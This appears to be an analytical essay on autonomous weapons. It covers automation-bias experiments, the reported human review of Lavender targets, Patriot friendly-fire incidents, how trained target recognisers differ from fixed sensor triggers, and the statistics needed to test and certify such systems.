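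In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested the problem on a much larger scale, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

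People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a little background in AI seemed to rely on the AI more than those with the least or the most. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

However, switching does not necessarily indicate automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are mostly guessing have good reason to take advice. Those who did well in practice switched less often, which suggests that some of the reliance was sensible.

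Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

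This is encouraging, but it may not show that military training protects people from automation bias. The cadets were already far better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians. The paper allows for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people got used to AI in that time. The authors say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

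The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested, although in the experiment this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it would be sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. But an army that tells its operators a recogniser has passed every test should expect them to challenge it less, even if the tests were poor.

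The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably inflated. If it were accurate, distrust would be a far bigger problem than automation bias. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

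Neither experiment is strong evidence of how people would perform during a long shift at a console. The AI was wrong about half the time, the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. A weapon that armed forces were willing to use would be right far more often, and this may make people worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for weapons, a better recogniser will make fewer wrong suggestions, but the operator will catch a smaller share of them.

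The experiments also could not test what happens when the machine gives no alert. If it does not flag an ambulance next to the target, the operator has no alert to accept or reject.

### Twenty seconds per target

The most disputed evidence about human review comes from Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza. Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because it helps suggest people as targets but does not attack them. +972 Magazine published the original accusations, but its article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes the same distinction.

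In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and that the army knew it was only 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024). One officer called the reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man (Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024).

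If this is what happened, the short time spent on each check was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the program marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whom it wrongly marked as a militant. Reviewers could have spent ten minutes confirming each target's sex and still missed the second kind of error.

The Israeli military rejected this description. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that the military told The Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the military also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

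Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The military's statement and the officers' accounts could both be true, since the officers may not have done what the statement says analysts must do.

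The arithmetic makes the officers' account plausible but does not prove it. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, it takes more than 12,000 hours, or 51 days for 20 analysts working 12 hours a day. The Conversation cites another Israeli intelligence source, who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

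An approval can therefore be recorded without anyone testing the machine's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues' version would not entirely remove this concern, because if commanders chose to accept a certain share of errors, a conscientious analyst would follow the rules by passing on a name above the threshold.

### When checking works better

A reviewer needs information from a source other than the machine under review, one that could be right when the machine is wrong. The reviewer does not have to see the target with the naked eye. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and they still consider the pilot to be in control. For the Tornado, a link to the wider air picture might have provided such a source, whereas another look at the same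 radar symbol could not have.

Reviewers also need time, and they need to use it for checking. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, far longer than a ship's gun crew may get, but it had been trained to engage early.

Reviewing many cases wears people down, especially when almost all are false alarms or almost all are correct. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, compares military AI with a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with an unexplained error message. Operators had to press P to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and the habit became so strong that one repeatedly restarted the machine while it was giving a patient overdoses. Operators of targeting software with a high hit rate could form a similar habit, because someone who approves 200 correct suggestions before the first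 wrong one has had no practice at refusing.

Practice at refusing is the easiest condition for armies to provide. After 2003 the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training, and instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomes this but also wants "tough cases" that challenge trainees and longer assignments in the job. When he wrote, training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when the test departed from its script.

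Software design can also help reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify an output for themselves. Adding an explanation of the machine's reasoning can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or too demanding. A targeting screen might, for example, ask the operator to identify the vehicle before it shows the recogniser's answer. This would add a few seconds per target, which a team under pressure to approve hundreds of targets would probably resent.

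Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes often depends more on the organisation than on the individual. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the army's use of the Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis. It finds that doctrine, training and certification can lead organisations to use similar technology quite differently, and can build in automation bias or reduce it. It adds that mishaps remain possible even when an organisation succeeds in reducing the bias.

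Refusing to fire can also be dangerous. If the 15 tracks on the battery's screen had been real, the crew's scepticism would have been disastrous. After the second Patriot accident, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for this, so in practice the rule kept the Patriot out of combat. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

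### People misidentify targets too

None of this shows that an unaided person would do better. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. The pilots had first flown past to look at the helicopters, but mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. The shootdown killed 26 people (GAO, 1997), far more than the two Patriot accidents combined.

In March 2003, the day after a Patriot destroyed the Tornado, an American A-10 attack jet fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. Investigators blamed poor communications and a changed battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). The verdict on the Patriot crew was much the same. Both reports describe competent people with poor information about who was where, although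 a computer classified the target only in the Patriot case.

More recent cases are often hard to attribute to either human or machine error. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. After a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident could become an argument against automated air defence or against human pilots, depending on which account is right.

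A fair comparison is between whole arrangements, none of which includes a perfect human supervisor. Examples are a recogniser with a hurried operator, the same recogniser with a rested operator and a second sensor, and a pilot with no recogniser. Each would have to be tested on similar targets in similar conditions. The comparison would also have to count real threats that got through, because a crew that never fires makes no false engagements. How much a given reviewer reduces errors can then be partly calculated.

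The Patriot's record in 2003 shows why an assessment of human checks should count the threats they might let through as well as the mistakes they prevent. The US Army said its batteries shot down all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, called this a "substantial success" despite the accidents. A slower, more suspicious crew would probably have saved the British Tornado jet that a Patriot battery shot down by mistake, but it might also have let some of the nine missiles through to the troops below.

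## How does a trained target recogniser differ from a fixed sensor?

The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003 applied criteria that engineers had written by hand. A trained recogniser also applies a rule, but a computer derived that rule from examples. With either kind, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the user does not choose the exact target, time or place, so how well the user can predict the outcome depends heavily on the rule.

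### How fixed triggers discriminate

A pressure mine fires when the load on its plate passes a set value. If that value is high enough, a person can walk over the mine safely, but a school bus will set it off just as a tank would.

A magnetic sea mine is slightly more selective. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the mine fires when the field around it changes enough. A wooden fishing boat may pass safely, but a cargo ship is in as much danger as a warship of the same size. In the Second World War, navies used electric cables to cancel out a hull's magnetism. Designers responded with mines that fired only if they also detected engine noise, or only after several ships had passed.

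A heat-seeking missile steers towards a strong source of infrared radiation. Early versions sometimes steered towards the sun, and pilots could draw them away with burning flares. Some later seekers compare the radiation at two wavelengths, because a flare gives off a different mix of wavelengths from an engine. This comparison can't distinguish a bomber from an airliner, so somebody still has to point the missile at the right aircraft.

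Weapons that home on radar transmissions, such as the Harpy, which stores a library of signals, can use a much more specific description of their targets. But a signal identifies the model of radar, not its owner. Russia and Ukraine have both used the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a match with its radar would not show which army was operating it.

The M93 Hornet, an American anti-tank mine of the 1990s, compared sound and ground vibration with stored signatures of vehicles. When a suitable vehicle came within about 100 metres, the mine turned towards it and launched a small munition over it. An infrared sensor on the munition scanned the ground, and the warhead fired only if that sensor also detected a target. The infrared check used different evidence, so a noise mistaken for a vehicle would not necessarily set off the warhead. The programme ended in 1997 after 441 mines,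 because each cost about $119,000 and the Soviet tank armies they were meant to stop no longer threatened Western Europe.

People call such weapons "smart mines", but the label also covers features other than recognition. A mine that destroys itself after a set period may have a very simple trigger, and so may mines that move to close a gap in a minefield. The XM1100 Scorpion, a later American design, could detect and track vehicles by itself, and an operator up to 3 km away could switch it off to let friendly vehicles through. The switch limited when the weapon was allowed to attack but did not improve its ability to recognise targets.

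### How a trained recogniser gets its rule

Engineers start with a large collection of images in which people have marked and named the objects. The recogniser is a long calculation that turns the pixels of an image into scores. Its parameters, often tens of millions of numbers, determine what the scores will be. Training adjusts them in small steps:

1. The recogniser scores a batch of labelled images.
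2. A formula measures how far the scores are from the labels.
3. The training software changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. The process repeats until the error on a separate set of images stops falling.

Many recognisers finish by converting a raw output *z* for each class into scores that add up to one:

score for class *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*) over all classes)

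Suppose the raw outputs for a vehicle are 3 for "lorry", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "car". The scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. The error is 0.17 if the vehicle is a lorry, which barely changes the parameters, and 2.17 if it is a bus, which changes them much more.

With this formula, the scores add up to one whatever the image shows, so if the only classes are lorry, bus and car, an image of a combine harvester may well get a high score for "lorry". Designers can add a class for "none of these", or score each class separately, but no training set can include everything that a weapon should ignore.

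A confidence score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. For each detector, they chose the confidence threshold that best balanced people found against false alarms in clear images. On one set of wilderness photographs, these thresholds were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. A commander who requires a minimum score of 0.90 is therefore setting a very different condition depending on the software.

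The rule also depends on who labelled the examples and how carefully. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to label the locations of vehicles in aerial images, and people then checked every label. The checkers accepted only 48.3% of the labels for images of industrial Los Angeles, so a recogniser trained on the unchecked labels would have learned from examples that were wrong about half the time.

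### Does the weapon go on learning?

Engineers can freeze a trained recogniser's parameters before they deploy it, so "machine learning" need not mean that a weapon keeps learning during a battle. A frozen recogniser applies the same calculation throughout its deployment and should give identical images the same scores. If a recogniser goes on learning in use, its parameters keep changing, so the version that later selects a target is not the one that engineers tested.

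A frozen recogniser, whose parameters no longer change, can surprise its users when it is given an image that nobody tested. One that is still learning may surprise them even with a familiar image, because its rule may have changed. After an accident, investigators can reproduce a frozen recogniser's mistake by running the same image through a copy of it. If the recogniser was still learning, they also need a record of its parameters at the moment of the attack.

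Some arrangements fall in between. An army might collect images from each mission, retrain the recogniser at base, test it and load the new version before the next flight. The software is then frozen during every attack but changes from week to week. Some tracking software also updates its stored picture of a marked object as a drone approaches and the object looks larger. This narrow form of learning in use adds no new class of target, but the software can drift onto a neighbouring object.

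Scholars disagree about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include self-learning. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that it should not. They want a basic definition that is accurate and useful and leaves later debates open. In their view, software that could rewrite its own program in the field would almost certainly fail the tests a weapon must pass before use. Including self-learning would therefore make all autonomous weapons unlawful by definition, without any need to examine a real one.

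The proposed wording closely follows the American definition, with two main additions. "Machine-based" excludes war dogs, which could otherwise qualify, and "if properly functioning" keeps a weapon within the definition when it is temporarily broken.

Lundgren and Wood mainly criticise a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. It describes an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal and "may also be endowed with" abilities to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood say that deploying any weapon with such a capability would be illegal. This goes too far, because the word "may" makes rule-changing optional, and the internal-state requirement is easy to meet: even a sea mine that counts ships changes its internal state every time one passes. Their stronger point is that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume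 continuous learning. Those criticisms do not automatically apply to a weapon with a frozen recogniser, even if it fits the 2022 definition.

Britain's defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, under which an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". It also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was designed to support that statement.

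Their own definition has the opposite problem. They criticise the usual American and Red Cross definition as too broad because it covers landmines and anti-radiation missiles, but theirs covers much the same weapons. They accept this and suggest adding terms for particular purposes, such as which functions a machine performs or whether it targets people. Self-learning could be one such addition, and they think weapons with it would probably be illegal to use and worth banning in advance. None of their ten suggested additions distinguishes a recogniser trained beforehand and then frozen from a hand-written rule. They say the list is incomplete, and this distinction would be a sensible addition because a frozen recogniser raises problems of its own.

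### Five points of comparison

| | Fixed sensor trigger | Frozen trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Targets it can describe | Things with a distinctive weight, heat, sound or signal | Things that people can label in enough examples |
| Inspecting the rule | Engineers can usually read it | Engineers can read the parameters but seldom the reasons behind a score |
| Source of errors | Something harmless meets the rule | The same, and the rule may also rest on accidents in the examples |
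| New surroundings | Physics often suggests what will go wrong | Testers mostly have to find out by trying |
| Updates | Usually change a known part of the rule | Retraining can change the response to any image |

The wider range of targets is the main military attraction. A camera can see a parked lorry that has a cold engine, makes no sound and sends out no radar signal. Some newer detectors accept a written description, so a user can name an object without training the software on it, but they have not worked well on aerial images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, tested three of them on finding cars in aerial images of Utah. The three scored between 8.7% and 17.9% on average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Ordinary detectors scored at least 50%,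 even though none of them had trained on images of Utah. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that detectors of this kind did reasonably well on simple aerial images and worst on a crowded collection with 37 similar types of vehicle, ship and building, which call for the kind of fine distinction a weapon would often have to make.

A fixed sensor's rule is easier to inspect than a trained recogniser's, but the difference is partly one of degree. Vehicle signatures like the Hornet's have to come from measurements of real vehicles, so a fixed trigger can also depend on examples. But people decide which properties to compare and how close the match must be. If such a mine attacked a tractor, engineers could look for the property that the tractor shared with a tank. Nobody chooses the properties that a trained recogniser uses. If most of its training pictures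 of rocket launchers came from snowy fields, the score for "rocket launcher" might rise whenever a picture contains snow, and nobody could find this out by reading the software.

Weapons with fixed sensors can also be fooled by decoys and hit the wrong target. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine pilots fired two radar-guided Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. By the usual account, a cloud of chaff drew the missiles away from a frigate, and they hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying military supplies. Twelve people died. To deceive a fixed sensor, an enemy generally has to imitate or hide the quantity it measures, so the sensor's designers know roughly what to guard against. A trained recogniser may also respond to patterns that people would not notice or think relevant, which makes it harder to anticipate how an enemy might deceive it.

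### How much accuracy is lost in new surroundings?

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of the research, separates several reasons why a recogniser can lose accuracy. The images may look different, as they do in fog, or the mix of objects may change. The objects may also appear at different sizes, in denser groups or against different backgrounds. These changes often occur together.

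A change in the mix of military and civilian vehicles can be dangerous even if the recogniser's error rates stay the same. Suppose it labels as military 95% of military lorries and 2% of civilian ones. On a road with equal numbers of each, about 2% of the lorries it labels military are civilian. With 50 civilian lorries for every military one, that share rises to 51%. The same would happen with a fixed trigger that had the same error rates.

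Fang and colleagues trained four car detectors on aerial images of Selwyn, a district in New Zealand, and tested them on equally detailed images of Utah. The detectors scored between 53.1% and 63.2%. Detectors trained on other parts of Utah scored at least 25.7% higher. The New Zealand images mostly showed town cars on orderly roads, while the Utah images had more off-road vehicles and a lot of sand and rock. Training the detectors on artificial images of Utah instead raised the scores to between 68.8% and 75.4%. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, but only because Fang and colleagues knew where the detectors would be used and had images of the place.

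Panev and colleagues looked for the kinds of scene that detectors handle poorly. They trained three detectors on each of three collections of real aerial images, then tested all nine versions on 5,453 generated images of towns, forests, deserts and other settings. All nine scored more than one percentage point lower on urban scenes than overall, and seven did so on industrial scenes. The urban result matters for military use because a false engagement is likely to hurt the most people in a town. Extra training on real images of the weak scenes improved eight of the nine versions, by up to 13 points. However, the researchers measured that gain on the generated images, so it is weaker evidence of how much the detectors would improve over a real town.

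Camera height also affects how well a recogniser performs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, cites earlier results in which two standard detectors scored 30% and 50% lower on aerial images than on ground-level images. People in the aerial images are often tiny, which would make them harder for any detector to find, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar viewpoint.

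Poor light causes the largest losses. In clear images, the three detectors in *AegisBench* found between 74.5% and 89.1% of the people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then altered the images to simulate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and darkness. With the light reduced to about 4.5% of the original, roughly a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. With a third of the light left, one detector still found 45% of the people in the wilderness photographs, while another found none. The people were evidently still visible in the images at that level, so the recogniser had failed rather than the camera.

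Some of the other results would have been hard to predict. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, but in one set of images a detector found 39% of the people through smoke and only 6% through dust. The experiment did not establish why. Glare from water instead raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, at which point almost half of its detections were wrong. A weapon that used such a detector to find targets would be more dangerous in glare than in darkness.

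The simulated darkness may exaggerate the problem, but one of the detectors also did badly in a small test on real images, finding only 2 of 759 people in drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. The photographs showed city streets, while the detector had been trained on rescue scenes, and there was no daytime comparison, so darkness may not explain all of the failure. The paper is a preprint by two authors at an American high school, though they have released their code and results for others to check. None of the experiments described here tested a weapon, and a military drone might carry a thermal camera, which does not need daylight.

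Missed detections produce no warning. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a frame without detections looks the same to an operator whether the area is empty or the software has failed to detect the people in it. If a weapon uses a recogniser only to find targets, a miss usually means that the weapon does not attack, but if it also uses one to check for nearby civilians, missing a civilian can allow an attack to go ahead.

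Fixed sensors can also work badly in new surroundings. Frozen soil can stop a pressure plate from sinking, and traffic noise can drown out the sound of a tank. But an engineer who knows that a mine responds to weight can work out that frost might affect it and that the colour of the ground will not, though ground colour might greatly affect a trained recogniser.

### Does an update make it a different weapon?

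When engineers add a radar to the Harpy's library, they can say what has changed. The munition may now attack that radar, and its response to other radars should stay the same unless their signals are similar to the new one's. Retraining a recogniser can change its response to images unrelated to the reason for the update.

*AegisBench* gave its three detectors extra training on moderately dark images to help them find people in much darker ones. In the darkest simulated images, the detectors then found between 6% and 19% of the people, up from none. Across 24 other conditions, such as smoke and glare, one detector improved by an average of 3.7 percentage points, another got worse by 1.9 points, and the third got worse by 4.3 points. The third also lost 3 points in clear daylight images. The extra training might not help much at night either, since the only retrained detector tested on real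 night photographs found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2.

More training data does not reliably improve a recogniser. When Panev and colleagues added randomly chosen images to one training collection, instead of images of the scenes where the detectors were weak, two of the three detectors got worse in most types of scene.

A retrained recogniser should therefore count as a new one for testing, even if the drone, camera and list of targets are the same. Updates to fixed sensors can also do harm. Adding one civilian air-traffic radar to the Harpy's library by mistake could do more damage than a small retraining of a recogniser. But the mistake would be in a single entry, and anyone who read the list could find it.

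## How much proof would justify giving the machine more authority?

An armed force could start a recogniser at a low grade of authority, collect evidence about its mistakes, and raise the grade only when the evidence is good enough. Under this *staged authorisation*, a weapon might pass through four stages, which roughly match levels 2 to 5 of Sharkey's scale.

| Stage | What the machine may do | Evidence needed first |
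|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Point out possible targets for an operator to choose among | Tests on stored images and in simulation |
| Approval | Select a target that an operator must approve | Few false suggestions in the places where the army plans to use it |
| Veto | Attack unless an operator objects in time | Trials that show how many mistakes operators stop in the time they would have |
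| Limited independence | Attack without an operator, within a set area, period and class of target | Few enough mistakes with no reviewer at all |

Every increase in a weapon's authority has to be reversible. The army might reduce that authority by one stage after a false engagement, a software update or a move to a new region, or because nobody has been monitoring the weapon's results.

No armed force appears to have publicly adopted this whole sequence. The closest official idea is "task-based certification", which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends. Testers certify a system for particular tasks and withhold certification where the evidence is too thin. A drone might qualify to look for radar vehicles in a desert years before it qualifies to look for lorries in a town. The guidebook is only advisory, and its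 certifications differ by task, whereas the four stages differ by the operator's role. It also assumes that a system will take on more tasks over time. That expectation could create pressure to advance weapons on schedule, so an army should be willing to leave a weapon at one stage for its whole service life.

The early stages can supply evidence for the later ones. While the machine only makes suggestions, staff can compare them with the targets that operators choose. Operators should record their own choice before they see the machine's, so that automation bias doesn't affect the comparison. To find the targets the machine missed, someone also has to examine a sample of the objects it didn't suggest.

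### Rare targets and false selections

A recogniser might find 95% of lawful targets and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. If it scans 10,000 objects and 100 are lawful targets, it makes 95 correct selections and 99 false ones, because it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. If half of the 10,000 objects are lawful targets, it makes 4,750 correct selections and 50 false ones.

Some common measures hide this problem. *Accuracy* is the share of all objects the recogniser classifies correctly, *recall* is the share of real targets it finds, and *precision* is the share of its selections that are correct. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic operations, requires test strategies to include measures like these. With 100 targets, the recogniser's accuracy is almost 99%, but its precision is only 49%. Software that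 never selected anything would have slightly higher accuracy, because it would be right about all 9,900 other objects.

Precision depends on the share of objects that are targets (*p*), the recall (*r*) and the share of other objects that the recogniser wrongly flags (*f*):

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the army wants 95% of the objects selected to be real targets, and recall (the share of targets the recogniser finds) stays at 95%. If half the objects are targets, the recogniser can wrongly flag up to 5% of non-targets. If only 1% are targets, it can wrongly flag about 0.05% of non-targets, or one in 2,000. A test on a range with as many tanks as civilian cars is therefore weak evidence for letting the weapon select targets on a main road, where far fewer of the vehicles are likely to be targets.

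### Raising the threshold or adding a reviewer

The army can reduce false selections by raising the confidence threshold. At a higher threshold, the recogniser might find 70% of the targets and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other objects. The army could also keep the original threshold and add a reviewer. A careful reviewer might accept every correct selection and stop 80% of the false ones, while a hurried one might stop only 20%.

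| 10,000 objects | Correct selections | False selections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, original threshold | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 5,000 targets, original threshold | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 targets, higher threshold | 70 | About 10 | 88% |
| 100 targets, original threshold, careful reviewer | 95 | About 20 | 83% |
| 100 targets, original threshold, hurried reviewer | 95 | About 79 | 55% |

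The higher threshold gives up 25 lawful targets and avoids 89 false selections. It also gives a reviewer more time for each selection. Reviewing 194 selections at two minutes each takes about six and a half hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend nearly five minutes on each of 80 selections. If a careful reviewer stopped 80% of the ten remaining false selections, two would be left. That rate is probably too hopeful, since objects that wrongly receive high scores, such as an ambulance built on a lorry chassis, may fool people too.

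The case for moving to the last stage also depends on how good the reviewers are. Removing the careful reviewer would add about 79 false selections, compared with only about 20 for the hurried one. An army with poor reviewers could therefore argue that making the machine independent would add very few false selections. But giving the reviewers more time would prevent more of them than keeping the current arrangement or removing the reviewers.

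### What does a score of 0.90 mean?

A commander who sets a threshold of 0.90 needs to know how often objects with that score are targets. Engineers can check by grouping test results by score. If 1,000 objects scored close to 0.90 and about 900 of them were targets, the scores in that range are well *calibrated*. If only 700 were, the recogniser's scores in that range are too high.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the recogniser's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores. In the earlier example, raw outputs of 3 for "lorry", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "car" gave "lorry" a score of 0.84. Dividing all three by 2 lowers that score to 0.63. The correction makes the scores more realistic, but it keeps the classes in the same order, so the recogniser is no better at telling a lorry from a bus.

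Calibration can fail as soon as the mix of objects changes. Suppose half the objects in a test were targets, and 90% of the objects that scored 0.90 were targets. That score raised the odds that an object was a target from even to 9 to 1. On a road where only 1% of objects are targets, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. An army that knew the new mix could correct for it, but in wartime it will rarely know how many civilians are using a road.

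Dust, darkness or camouflage causes a different problem. It changes the images, so the scores may no longer separate targets from other objects as they did in the test. Engineers then need labelled images from the new conditions to recalibrate the scores. Until they have them, nobody knows how likely an object scored 0.90 is to be a target. In its manual, the Department of Defense tells test organisations to enable timely detection of "data drift", a change in the data that reaches the software. Under staged authorisation, a drift alarm could automatically return the weapon to the approval stage.

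### How many tests are enough?

A long run of successful tests proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 5% for an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In the invented example, a false-selection rate of 0.1% still meant about ten false selections.

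To support a claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs. To support a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without an error.

The trials must also be independent and measure the relevant kind of error. If 3,000 video frames show only 100 different buses, they are closer to 100 trials than to 3,000, and 100 trials without an error only support the claim that the error rate is below about 3%. Measuring how often the recogniser mistakes other things for tanks requires pictures of those other things, because pictures of tanks can only show how often it misses a tank.

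A test result covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. If they spread 3,000 trials evenly over 30 combinations of weather, light and terrain, each combination gets only 100. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Ten factors with eight settings each produce more than a billion. The guidebook therefore recommends statistical methods for choosing what to test, extensive simulation, and automated searches for the conditions in which a system starts to fail. Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials on dusty roads, but the reliability of the results depends on how accurately it models the dust.

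An average error rate is also a poor guide to performance against enemies who are trying to cause errors. If they discover a paint scheme that the recogniser always misreads, they will use it as often as they can. The manual therefore requires realistic tests to include attempts to deceive the software and to corrupt its data.

Armed forces also change how they use their weapons. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles, but they could watch the target and adjust their technique. An autonomous weapon might have nobody to do that, so an army that wanted to use one against a new kind of target should start again at a lower stage.

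### What retraining does to the evidence

Once a model is retrained, the 3,000 trials are evidence about an older version, so testers need new trials to make the same claim about the new one. The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train their models, and what retesting follows. It also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit other hardware. Testers therefore need to run their trials on the version that will fly, after any retraining or compression.

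Testers can't keep reusing the same images, because developers who have seen them can tune the recogniser to pass. The manual requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that testers withhold from the developers. The test set should include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

Even a secret test provides weaker evidence if developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose they submit 14 retrained versions, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, and testers give each one 3,000 new trials. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing without an error, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one will. An army that reported only the successful test would make the recogniser look more accurate than it is.

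Frequent updates increase the testing burden. If a unit can check the recogniser on 100 civilian objects a day, reaching 3,000 takes a month, and weekly retraining will have produced about four newer versions by then. Staged authorisation is a reasonable compromise. The old version keeps its authority while the new one builds its own record under operator approval. Under the manual, testers should also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if a system in service performs badly.

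A weapon that keeps learning in use could hardly stay at the upper stages. The guidebook warns that test results for such a system are only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, which could hinder a mission across brown ground. The system might also gradually lose its training for rare but very important situations, which for a weapon could include meeting an ambulance.

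### Who checks the evidence?

American requirements are fairly demanding on paper. The directive calls for rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the manual adds detailed procedures. However, the manual concentrates on software trained on labelled examples. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, because the methods for testing them are not mature enough.

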